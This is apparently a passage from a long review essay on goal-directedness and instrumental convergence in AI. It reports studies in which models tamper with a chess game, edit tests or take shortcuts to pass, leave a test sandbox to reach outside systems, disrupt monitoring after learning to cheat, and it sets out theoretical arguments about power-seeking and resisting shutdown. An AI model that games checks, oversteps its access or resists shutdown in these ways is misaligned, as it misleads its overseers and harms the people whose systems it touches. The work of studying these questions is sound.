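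MacDermott thinks the AI could know how to break into servers and never consider it. An AI that learns research by imitating people picks up their ways of working and learns to combine them in new ways. If breaking into servers isn't among those ways, the idea may not come up, even without a rule against it. Gillen at first thought MacDermott meant that the AI had such a rule. Gillen agreed that an AI with that rule could exist and be stable, but thought that training the rule into it would be about as hard as training in the right goal.

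On this view, how much a system knows is separate from how widely it plans. MacDermott suggested that the same system might choose chess moves by looking ahead but choose jokes by repeating ones it had heard, without considering their effect.

Gillen replies that a researcher keeps noticing that some piece of knowledge is missing, takes steps to get it, and uses it in the rest of the plan. An AI that makes new discoveries must have learned this pattern from thousands of different cases. The pattern must also work in unfamiliar cases, or the AI would not discover anything new. The same pattern applies when the AI runs short of computing power. It notices the shortage, thinks of places where it might find more, and tries them in turn.

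MacDermott doubted that competence works this way. Familiar AI systems improve largely by storing more useful computation in advance. A chess program that searches with excellent learned estimates of each position does the same kind of search as one that uses a few hand-written rules, but it behaves much more like a determined player. Our chess network is an even clearer case, since it plays at grandmaster level without any separate search.

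Gillen answered that stored solutions help least when an obstacle is completely new, and that original research is full of new obstacles. Gillen called the crux the claim that any truly novel six-month project would have more than ten parts that differ more from the training data than the steps for getting extra processors do. An AI that could manage those parts would then have no special difficulty getting the processors. MacDermott could not refute this but was not persuaded.

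MacDermott and Gillen both recognised that much depends on what "differ" means. Some language models can name Tom Cruise's mother but can't name her son when given her name. MacDermott used this to argue that what a model can find in its own memory depends on how the question arises, so a search for missing knowledge may overlook things the model knows. Gillen accepted that some facts are hard to retrieve, but thought the procedure for looking for them would always be available.

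MacDermott then imagined training a capable research model in three odd ways:

- It must answer "blah" whenever the prompt contains "blah".
- It must never use the letter g in its written reasoning.
- It earns extra reward for favouring one particular scientist's style of research.

MacDermott expected the first kind of training to produce a shortcut that bypassed the model's planning, and the other two to change which strategies the model generated but not the goal it used to compare them. Gillen conceded the first case, at least for a single word, but was less sure about the others, because a tendency towards one style could come from a changed preference, a filter on ideas, a belief or hundreds of small biases, and each would carry over to new situations differently.

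MacDermott and Gillen came to agree that things other than goals shape what a capable AI does, and that training can produce them. They disagree about whether these things last. MacDermott expects them to carry over to new situations, while Gillen expects the general pattern of solving the problem to override them often. For example, an agent with a peculiar research style might notice after six months that it rarely has certain kinds of idea, and try to correct this. Gillen thinks the style would be much more durable if it were part of the agent's goal.

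Commenters discussed whether people could prevent this kind of self-correction. One suggested blocking an AI from reflecting above a certain level while leaving it free to revise its ordinary plans. Another replied that the block would have to hold through six months of work on an impossible problem, even though it hindered a solution.

Suppose an agent gets stuck 100 times during a project, and each time there is a 1% chance that it thinks of taking computers it has no right to use. The chance that it thinks of this at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A habit of not thinking of such plans must therefore be extremely reliable to last through a long project. An agent that thinks of the plan can still reject it, but then our safety depends on its goal or a rule rather than on the habit.

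### Tasks with no honest solution

In 2025 Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, tested what language models do when the intended way of doing a task fails. They told the models to win against a strong chess engine and gave them access to the computer that ran the game. Some of the models were reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they act. Two of these, OpenAI's o1-preview and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, often tampered with the game without any hint that they should. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tampered with it only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

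This result fits the MIRI staff member's account, because systems that could affect the game by means other than moving pieces sometimes did. It doesn't refute *Chess bots do not have goals*, since these models had far broader training than a chess program. The result is also hard to interpret, because telling a model only to win may imply that any method is allowed. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, count the experiment as evidence but call it a toy setting.

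*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed much of the ambiguity. The researchers took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and altered each task's tests to contradict its written specification. In one version they changed the expected result of a single test, and in the other they added a test that conflicted with an existing one. They told the models to follow the specification and not to modify the tests. A model could therefore pass only by breaking its instructions, so the pass rate measured how often it cheated.

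Among tasks in which one test had been changed, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of those from large software projects but 2.9% of those that were short, self-contained problems. It cheated on 54% of the large-project tasks with conflicting tests. Some models cheated mostly by editing the tests, while others found several ways to pass them without doing what the specification asked.

Zhong and colleagues also varied the conditions. These are the results for GPT-5 on tasks with conflicting tests:

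| Change | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, short problems | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions, large projects | 66% | 54% |
| An option to stop and alert a person, large projects | 54% | 9% |

The last row is hard to reconcile with a goal of passing the tests by any means, because a model that stops doesn't pass them. GPT-5 seems to have been looking for an acceptable way to end the task, and it cheated much less when it had an honest one. The cheating rate of OpenAI's o3 also fell, from 49% to 12%, but the option to stop made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. In the models that Zhong and colleagues tried, hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost nothing but also made the models worse at the original, honest tasks. The drop in cheating shows only that the models could no longer cheat.

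MacDermott's view explains why the same model cheats much more in one context than in another, and Gillen's explains why a model that can't pass a test honestly looks for another way. We can't use the experiment to decide between them, because altering a test is a familiar tactic in programming and a model might have learned it as a habit.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally came across a case closer to Gillen's prediction. In its cybersecurity tests, a model must find a hidden string in a simulated network while staying within a set scope. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a test that a configuration error had made impossible. The model left the simulation and tried to reach AISI's own evaluation systems from the open internet, which set off a security alert but did no damage. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026)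 covers a much larger incident that July, in which OpenAI agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while trying to do well on a test.

In both cases the systems were apparently still trying to get a good result on a test, so their objective stayed narrow, but their means did not. These cases count against the idea that systems never think of plans outside the scope of their task. They don't show that the systems wanted power or resources for anything beyond the test.

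### Tasks with an honest solution

AI agents often cheat on tasks that have an honest solution, which suggests that cheating is not only a last resort. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks that could also be solved honestly. Five of the seven agents it tested took the shortcuts more than half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 took them most often, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 least often, at 20.8%. The rates were lower when the agents had more data, possibly because more data made the honest solution easier to find. Instructions that stressed valid methods lowered the average rate by only about 6 percentage points.

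Requests to use the intended route can fail completely. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review published by MIRI, reproduces results from a 2025 experiment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems:

| Addition to the prompt | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods that the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |

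The table doesn't show that asking for intended methods increases cheating. If each version had only 20 runs, for example, 80% and 95% would be 16 and 19 runs, and chance could easily produce that difference. But a system that placed no value on success by unintended means should have cheated rarely under every version, provided it understood what the designer intended.

In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, the most effective instructions told the model to stop and explain the problem instead of cheating. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that forbidding the specific trick reduced cheating by every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which already had a low rate. In real use, though, people often can't name the trick in advance. They also found that permission to skip an impossible task greatly reduced cheating by OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok 4, but had little effect on the other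 models or slightly increased their cheating.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' suite has eight settings, five of which don't involve programming. In one, a model must record confirmed sales but can reach its quota only by including invalid ones. In another, the model works in customer service and must end each conversation with a link for rating its work. The researchers measured how much more often it left out the link for an angry customer than for a friendly one. A model that left out the link at random would do so equally often for both, so a clear difference suggests that the model was protecting its rating. Every model they tested exploited its instructions in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most, and the two Claude models least.

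They also varied how much the models reasoned before acting. Extra reasoning might reduce cheating if cheating were mainly a habit, because the model could reconsider, but might increase it if cheating came from planning. All six models cheated more with high reasoning effort than with low, which somewhat supports the planning explanation, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. However, the two Claude models cheated at least as often with no reasoning as at any other setting, which fits the habit explanation better.

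AISI's analysis of its cybersecurity tests found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. When AISI asked models about their cheating afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. They may have misunderstood the rules in some of these cases.

The best evidence for habits comes from *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), which examined how agents cheated as well as how often. No agent cheated on a set of mathematics competition problems that gave them no opportunity to. On the five tasks where at least one agent cheated, each model family had a typical method. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 accounted for 24 instances of cheating, and in 22 of them the agent had prepared training data to match the test questions it had got wrong. OpenAI's models rarely did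 this. In 3 of their 4 instances, they reran the same procedure with different random settings and kept the best score.

A model that searches for whatever its plan lacks should find different methods in different situations, so this regularity supports MacDermott's view. It is only moderate evidence, because the tasks offered few openings and a planner would also reuse a method that worked. AISI saw more variety in its tests, where models often tried several methods and sometimes used more than one in a single run.

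Whether a model cheats also depends on how hard the task is. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight models three times on each of twenty tasks. The models tried to cheat on all but two tasks, both of which were among the easiest by the paper's measure. The paper concluded that Claude Opus 4.8, which served as a baseline, no longer showed the cheating reported in earlier Claude models. But Rogero cites an audit by Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, which examined 731 of the same model's attempts at a different benchmark. The audit found that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had looked up a known solution instead of working one out. A low rate of cheating on one set of tasks is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on another.

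### Capability and training

If Gillen's argument is right, cheating of this kind should become easier to find as systems get better at research. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), the cheating rate generally rose with each model release, up to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The comparison used only tasks that every model had apparently passed. It did not control for how easily agents could look up existing solutions, and the paper treats the trend as a description of the results, not a property of the models.

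AISI found no clear trend between cheating and capability among the five models in its analysis. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five attempted to cheat, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs. AISI concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. Rogero's review for MIRI also calls the evidence mixed, citing one benchmark on which more capable models cheated less and others on which they cheated more, except for one developer's models. MIRI has long warned about AI that pursues its goals by any means, so we might not expect it to emphasise that the evidence is mixed.

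Comparing a model with a later version of itself gives cleaner evidence about training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models in which developers had made the second from the first, mainly with reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. In every pair, the second model cheated more often than the first, by 32% to 170%. The average increase across models was 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports a larger difference on another benchmark, where DeepSeek-V3 cheated in 0.6% of cases and a version trained with reinforcement learning cheated in 13.9%.

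The larger increase in programming fits the idea that models learn particular tricks, since their training included many programming tasks. The increase elsewhere suggests that something more general carries over too. Part of the rise may reflect greater ability, because some of the original models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say they can't tell how much came from tricks that training rewarded and how much from the general style of reasoning it taught. Gillen and MacDermott disagree about nearly the same question.

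The newest results show that capable models don't necessarily cheat often. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published test results for 20 models in 25 scenarios. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the share of runs in which each agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, which was 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The other figures below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

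| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These figures are evidence against the claim that capability by itself makes systems depart from the intended approach to a task, since GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest public models and has the lowest rate. MacDermott can cite this as evidence that training can keep a very capable system on its task. Gillen can reply that the scenarios are ordinary tasks, while the disagreement is about long projects on which every ordinary approach has failed.

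Low rates of cheating also add up over many runs. If an agent cheats in 0.8% of runs and the runs are independent, the chance that it cheats at least once in 100 runs is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the agent has access to when it cheats.

### Random errors and skilled pursuit of something else

Cheating usually raises a score, which random behaviour would rarely do. But systems also fail in ways that don't raise a score, and these failures could be random or come from pursuing another goal.

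An early experiment showed that a system can competently pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end, skilfully avoiding obstacles but often missing the coin. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*.

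This experiment supports both sides of the argument about chess programs. Training had not distinguished between reaching the coin and reaching the end, as *Chess bots do not have goals* would predict. Even so, the agent still pursued a goal in the new levels, which was to run to the end. That goal was as limited as the intended one, since running to the end of a level involves nothing outside the game.

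Other training seems to have broader effects, even when the lesson is narrow. Rogero cites work by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. This difference shows that a model's conduct can depend strongly on context, as MacDermott argued.

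Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent failures are. They generally gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts. *Bias* measures how far its average answer is from the right one, and *variance* measures how much its answers scatter around that average:

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

Take a question with four options. Write 1 for the option the model chooses and 0 for the others, do the same for the correct answer, and add up the squared differences. A right answer then has an error of 0 and a wrong one has an error of 2. Here are four possible models:

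| How the model answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same wrong option every time | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Right 40% of the time, otherwise always the same wrong option | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| Right 40% of the time, otherwise any wrong option | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| Every option equally often | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |

Pure guessing scores only 50%, because the average guess is itself far from the right answer. The score therefore does not directly measure how random a system is. Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version based on probabilities, but found the same overall pattern with squared differences.

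The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Because harder questions usually take longer, the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate on average, but their errors were clearly more incoherent.

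Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they became less consistent or stayed about as consistent, though the result on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI's failures on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

This supports MacDermott's doubt that greater ability turns a system into a single-minded planner. It is much weaker evidence about cheating, because error in the programming tasks meant failing tests, so a model that cheated and passed every test would have had no error. Hägele and colleagues believe that the objectives in their tasks matched what people wanted. They worry that where an objective doesn't match, consistent bias towards it would come to dominate as models improve.

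Scatter can also shrink when a system corrects its mistakes. Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question and found that variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Averaging ten answers at a time from the third model in the table cuts its variance from 0.72 to 0.072 and leaves its bias² at 0.48. Its incoherence drops from 60% to 13%, so the remaining errors are mostly consistent.

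An agent acting in the world often can't undo a step and try again, so it can't average its actions like this. But it can check its work and recover from setbacks, which Gillen, like Soares, thinks long projects require. An agent that got good at this would lose much of its incoherence, whether or not it had the right goal.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. If the same holds for AI agents, an agent could acquire a definite aim while it was still too erratic to pursue it for long. Its early failures would then be a poor guide to what it would do once it became reliable.

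## What the answer does to the argument that advanced AI is dangerous

An agent that has become reliable is dangerous only if what it reliably does harms people. According to a well-known argument, it would, almost whatever its aim:

1. Sufficiently capable AI systems will maximise expected utility.
2. An agent that maximises almost any utility function does better if it has more resources and keeps running.
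3. So sufficiently capable AI systems will tend to gather resources and resist shutdown, even when this harms people.

The conclusion follows only if "maximise" means the same thing in both premises.

If a utility function can score whole histories, including the system's own actions, then every policy maximises one, as Shah pointed out, including the policies of capable systems. But it is then no longer true that most of these functions favour resources and survival. For each deterministic policy, there is a function that rewards only following that policy. If the system's first choice is whether to accept or avoid shutdown, half of these policies accept it, so half of these functions favour being switched off.

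If maximising means steering the world towards some outcome by any method that works, resources and survival will usually help, as they would help the robot that wants to twitch as often as possible. But a system can be capable without steering the world in this way, so anyone who uses the argument has to give a separate reason to expect that advanced AI will do so.

| What "maximises a utility function" means | Are capable systems like this? | Do resources and survival help? |
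|---|---|---|
| The system does what some function over whole histories rewards | Yes, like everything else | Only if the function happens to reward getting them |
| It steers the world towards some outcome by any means that work | Perhaps, but this needs a separate argument | Usually |
| It has a scoped utility function | Some may be, depending on their training | Only if they improve its results on the task in a way the function counts |

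A system with a scoped utility function has no reason to want power for its own sake, but it also has no reason to avoid harm outside the task. Suppose the research agent values only a finished project. If an eleventh computer would raise its chance of finishing from 90% to 91%, the agent would take that computer even if a hospital were using it.

### Money pumps and the missing theorem

Many people have tried to supply the separate reason with *coherence arguments*, in which they argue that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will accept avoidable losses. The usual illustration is a *money pump*. Suppose the research agent can rent one of three computer clusters, A, B and C. It prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, each strongly enough to pay $1 to switch. If it starts with A, it pays $1 for B, $1 for C and $1 to get A back. It now has the cluster it started with and $3 less, and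 it loses another $3 each time it repeats the cycle.

A capable agent would presumably notice this and change its preferences. But the example only gives it a reason to avoid circular preferences. To maximise expected utility, it must meet all four von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, including completeness, which rules out preferential gaps.

In 2023 Elliott Thornley argued that no theorem closes this gap. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem describes agents that meet the four conditions, but not what happens to those that violate them. *Dutch book* arguments restrict beliefs rather than preferences, showing that someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability can accept bets that guarantee a loss. The *complete class theorem* does concern avoidable losses, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

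Agents with incomplete preferences can also fall victim to a money pump, which the philosopher Johan Gustafsson has used to defend completeness. We can build one from projects A and B in the earlier example of a preferential gap. Let A− be a slightly slower and less accurate version of A. The agent prefers A to A−, but has no preference between B and either version of A. If it starts with A, it might swap A for B and then B for A−, ending up with a worse version of what it had, even if it knew about both offers in advance.

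Unlike the agent with circular preferences, which wants to make every swap, this agent's preferences allow it to refuse either one. Thornley suggests that it could follow a rule of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, it would refuse A− and keep B. Thornley showed that an agent can follow this rule without ever acting against its preferences if those preferences are transitive and it knows which offers are coming.

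Gustafsson objected that once A is no longer available, the agent has no reason to avoid A−, because a rational choice depends only on the remaining options. Thornley answered that the risk argument depends on predicting what advanced AI will do, and an AI could follow the rule whether or not doing so is rational. Another objection is that each option the agent turns down further restricts its later choices, until it behaves as though its preferences were complete. Thornley accepted that this could happen once the agent had turned down a wide enough range of options, but thought it might take a very long time or never happen.

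Shah replied to Thornley with a short theorem showing that if no one can lead an agent through a loop of choices that leaves it worse off, the agent has no circular preferences. Thornley agreed with the theorem but pointed out that it doesn't show that the agent maximises expected utility. The dispute was partly about which results count as "coherence theorems", and Shah accepted that there are none in Thornley's sense.

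An agent might also have to think for a long time to compare every pair of options, as completeness requires, and it might rarely meet anyone able to exploit the gaps in its preferences. Even if it closed every gap, it could still have a utility function over whole histories, like the robot that only twitches. Coherence arguments therefore don't show that a capable system will steer the world towards an outcome.

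### A pressure towards goals

Grace argues that coherence matters even if it doesn't rule out any behaviour, because it can make some behaviour more likely. We can always invent a utility function that fits what an agent did, but if its actual preferences conflict, it still has a reason to change. Grace compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The second couple will probably drive off once they settle the argument.

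In another of Grace's examples, an assistant program buys you a gym membership for $5 a week. It then switches to a $7 version with morning classes, and later saves $1 by agreeing that you will only go in the evenings. You now pay $6 a week for something worse than the $5 membership, which wastes at least $52 a year. The program may simply value agreeing with salespeople. But if it wants you to have both money and a good membership, it has a reason to change. Its makers also have a reason to fix it, and a program without this fault would have an advantage over it.

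Grace expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed on average. Suppose an agent is sometimes willing to trade ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen. It is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to come to want one exact sequence of trades. With a fixed rate, it wastes less and pursues one goal more consistently.

Grace doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is. People still make the choices that Allais described, so it hasn't been strong enough to make humans coherent. The pressure may not apply at all to a system with nothing like preferences. It also gives an agent no obvious reason to care about new things. The agent with a fixed price for red balls still cares only about balls, and a chess program that evaluated positions more consistently would have no reason to care about anything beyond the board.

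Ronny Fernandez gave Shah a different answer, proposing that a system is goal-directed when the best way to predict it is to treat it as maximising expected utility. The twitching robot is not goal-directed in this sense, because a short program that repeatedly prints "twitch" predicts it as accurately as a longer one that models the whole world and looks for the action with the highest utility. But as Dennett argued, we can predict a chess program better by assuming that it wants to win than by following its code. If a system is goal-directed in Fernandez's sense, we should expect it to seek resources and survival, because we would do so in its place.

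This definition makes the first premise informative, since the premise is no longer true of everything. Shah objected that the definition may describe our ignorance more than the system. Some of his relatives predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptops have goals, but they have no reason to fear that the laptops will take over. One answer is that a good definition should cover harmless things, such as mice, and that a system is more dangerous when the maximiser that best predicts it is more capable.

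The result of Fernandez's test also depends on where we apply it. The chess network passes on the board but not at the buttons, so the test gives us no reason to expect the network to look for extra computers. The first premise has to establish that a more capable system would be predictable as a maximiser across all its activities.

### Training on real outcomes

Yudkowsky argues that training favours coherence when it scores a system on later outcomes, because strategies that lead back to where they started get low scores. He thinks evolution acted similarly on animals, which usually behave as if they had ranked preferences.

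This is a better argument than coherence alone, because it explains why the system's behaviour would be organised around outcomes. Another researcher replied that the argument depends mostly on the assumption that the AI will care almost entirely about outcomes, and that this assumption needs its own defence. The researcher imagined a class of teenagers who trade on a pretend stock market and care only about making prices match their favourite funny numbers. They would pass up many easy profits. Someone answered that they would soon run out of money, and that traders with consistent strategies would take over the market. That seems right about the market, but the teenagers would have lost only money, which they didn't want.

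In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, an essay from around the start of 2019, Shah accepts that superintelligent AI will probably be goal-directed by default, because goal-directed systems are economically efficient. But he argues that this is a prediction about what people will build, so they could choose to build something else.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) sets out a version of the risk argument that relies on such a prediction. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so. He also argues that safe agents will be much harder to build than agents that have the wrong goals but still look attractive to use. Some of the agents with the wrong goals will then seek power over people, and their power-seeking will grow into a permanent and catastrophic loss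 of human control. Carlsmith's version needs evidence for each step but doesn't need a theorem about rational agents.

The evidence on shortcuts supports part of this, since agents trained to get results sometimes got them in unintended ways. But they were apparently still trying to do well on their tests. Christiano's objection also applies here, because a system that completes long tasks may pursue whatever its instructions name and let people change those instructions. Training on outcomes gives us reason to expect systems to steer towards results, but we can't infer from it how far beyond the task those results extend.

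### How many goals favour staying switched on

The argument's second premise is a version of instrumental convergence. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) formalises part of it. The paper examines how an optimal agent's behaviour changes when we shuffle the rewards among the states of a Markov decision process, assuming that there are finitely many states and that reward depends only on the state.

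In a small example, an agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a hallway that leads to a library and a workshop. It can't stay in the hallway, but it can stay in either room forever. The four states (off, hallway, library and workshop) each have a different reward, so there are 24 ways to rank them. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward switches itself off only if being off has a higher reward than both rooms. This is true in 8 of the 24 rankings, and in the other 16 the agent stays on. If the hallway led to 99 rooms, the agent would switch itself off in only one in a hundred of the possible rankings.

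Turner and colleagues proved generally that, under certain symmetries in the environment, at least as many shufflings of the rewards favour avoiding a given final state as favour ending up there. They define power as how well the agent could do from a given state, averaged over possible reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state averages a reward of 1/2, while an agent that can choose between two states averages 2/3.

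"At least half" is a weak sense of "most". *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised the figure to at least three quarters for the original paper's toy environment. It adds that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make dying immediately optimal for Pac-Man.

These numbers are counts of reward functions, but developers don't choose a reward function at random. Thorstad points out that an agent acts on the values it has, not on the values it would have if we rearranged them. An agent that values being off most has no reason to stay on just because it would do so under other orderings. Turner and colleagues agree that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but they think rewards that avoid harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. Their results apply only to optimal agents, and they conjecture but don't prove that such agents would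 gather resources at others' expense.

The count also depends on how we divide the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the off state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it can only do harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has 99 states and the hallway still leads to two rooms, the best of the 101 states is in Dreamland 98% of the time. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to go there.

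If that prediction is right, we could make AI safe by offering it Dreamland. If it's wrong because a sensible agent would see little difference between counting one sheep and counting another, then the number of states was also a poor way to predict behaviour in the original example. We can't settle this with more mathematics within the model, because we first have to decide which differences between outcomes an agent is likely to care about.

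### Random desires about the whole world

Gallow starts from desires about complete ways the world could go, including which action the agent chooses. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π might prefer not to interrupt its work to take over the world's resources. If we know nothing about an agent's desires and draw them at random, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two options in a single decision.

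Gallow found three biases in more complicated decisions, including one towards options that leave less to chance. In an example with three options that leave different amounts to chance, the agent chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

Another is towards keeping its current desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that guarantees it will choose the first prize. There are three possible results, two of which involve keeping its desires. If we draw the value of each result independently from the same distribution, the agent keeps its desires two times out of three.

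The third bias is towards having more choices later. If an agent with random desires can take today's prize or wait and choose from nine others, today's is its favourite only one time in ten, so it waits 90% of the time. But this isn't a bias towards survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it gets the same choice again. Other things being equal, many random desires would make it play, because playing leads to more possible futures.

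Even where a bias exists, it may not make any particular action likely. Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either. Gallow concludes that these biases support the prediction of catastrophe only weakly. This is a good objection to deriving the risk from ignorance alone, but we can't use it to predict what an agent will do if training has already made it care about results.

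### Different kinds of power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more truth in instrumental convergence. He defines an agent as having more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. He also draws utility functions at random, assuming that no outcome is favoured in advance and that no range of utility functions is ruled out. He excludes functions that assign every outcome the same utility, because a system with such a function has no goals.

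If one situation lets an agent do everything it could do in another, and more, a randomly chosen agent is more likely to choose it. If it also improves on the other situation in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will give something up or take some risk for it. Money, information and survival can come close to this. For example, an agent that survives can usually still choose to do nothing.

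Real choices normally open some possibilities and close off others, so the answer can depend on the goal. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict a random agent's choices. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One tool lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the others equally likely. A second tool lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. The table shows the expected utility of each tool for two agents that give every outcome a utility of 1 or 0.

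| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Happy with any of three outcomes | 1 | 5/6 |
| Happy with only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while the other wants a better chance of the one good outcome. We can't rank the tools by how much power they give in a way that predicts both agents' choices.

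Tarsney thinks the argument is strongest for agents that could gain nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost every goal is easier to achieve from that position. If future AI agents exist alongside many others of similar strength, seeking power will usually require sacrifices and carry risks, and we can predict much less about what they will do.

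Power in this sense doesn't always come at someone else's expense. In one of Tarsney's examples, friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with anything the others suggested, so each has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when they want different things and won't give way.

Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that power would help an agent, that the agent will pursue it, and that the agent will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Most people could use more money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. Similarly, an AI with slightly wrong values might want some power but be unwilling to cause a catastrophe to get it. An AI that placed a little too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but that alone would hardly make it dangerous.

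To support this, Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and explained why this would be wrong. The answer shows that a language model can understand what people mean by such an instruction, but it is weak evidence of how an agent would act, since models in the cheating experiments sometimes broke explicit instructions.

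### Goals limited in route, scale or time

These results don't directly cover many narrow goals. A utility function that doesn't vary at all with anything outside a task takes up no volume in the space of possible functions, so Tarsney's assumptions don't require us to give it any probability. Training could still produce one. We have to look at such a system's particular goal to know whether it would seek power.

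The rewards Turner and colleagues study depend only on states, so they leave out agents that care how they reach a state. Tarsney notes that an agent might be averse to seeking power and refuse to do so even when it would help. If we knew nothing about the agent, we should think it equally likely to be attracted to power, and the overall tendency might survive. But designers can deliberately train an agent to avoid certain methods, so we shouldn't assume its preferences are random. If the training succeeds, the agent has no reason to seek power by those methods. It can still have a reason to seek power by other methods, like the chess program that rents computers to win more games fairly.

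Limiting the scale of an agent's goal reduces what it could gain from power. Suppose an agent can try to take complete control, with a utility of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If ordinary work gives it an expected utility of 0.6, trying to take control is better when the chance of success is above 60%. If its goal is so modest that ordinary work gives it 0.99, the chance must be above 99%. The modest agent would rarely try to take control, but it would still accept extra power that required no sacrifice or risk if that made it slightly more certain to achieve its goal.

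A short time limit can remove an agent's reason to stay on. In the hallway example, an agent that cared only about its next reward would compare being off with being in the hallway. Each is better in 12 of the 24 orders, so the tendency to stay on disappears. With a longer deadline, such as the ten minutes for delivering milk, the agent still has a reason to seek resources it can use in time.

### Broad ability from bounded services

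If safety depends on such limits, we might build advanced AI out of limited parts. Drexler (2018) proposed *comprehensive AI services* in a talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, which he followed with a long report in 2019. People would have a growing collection of systems, each performing a task with limited time and resources, instead of one agent that can do everything. One of the services would be developing new services, so the collection could eventually cover any task.

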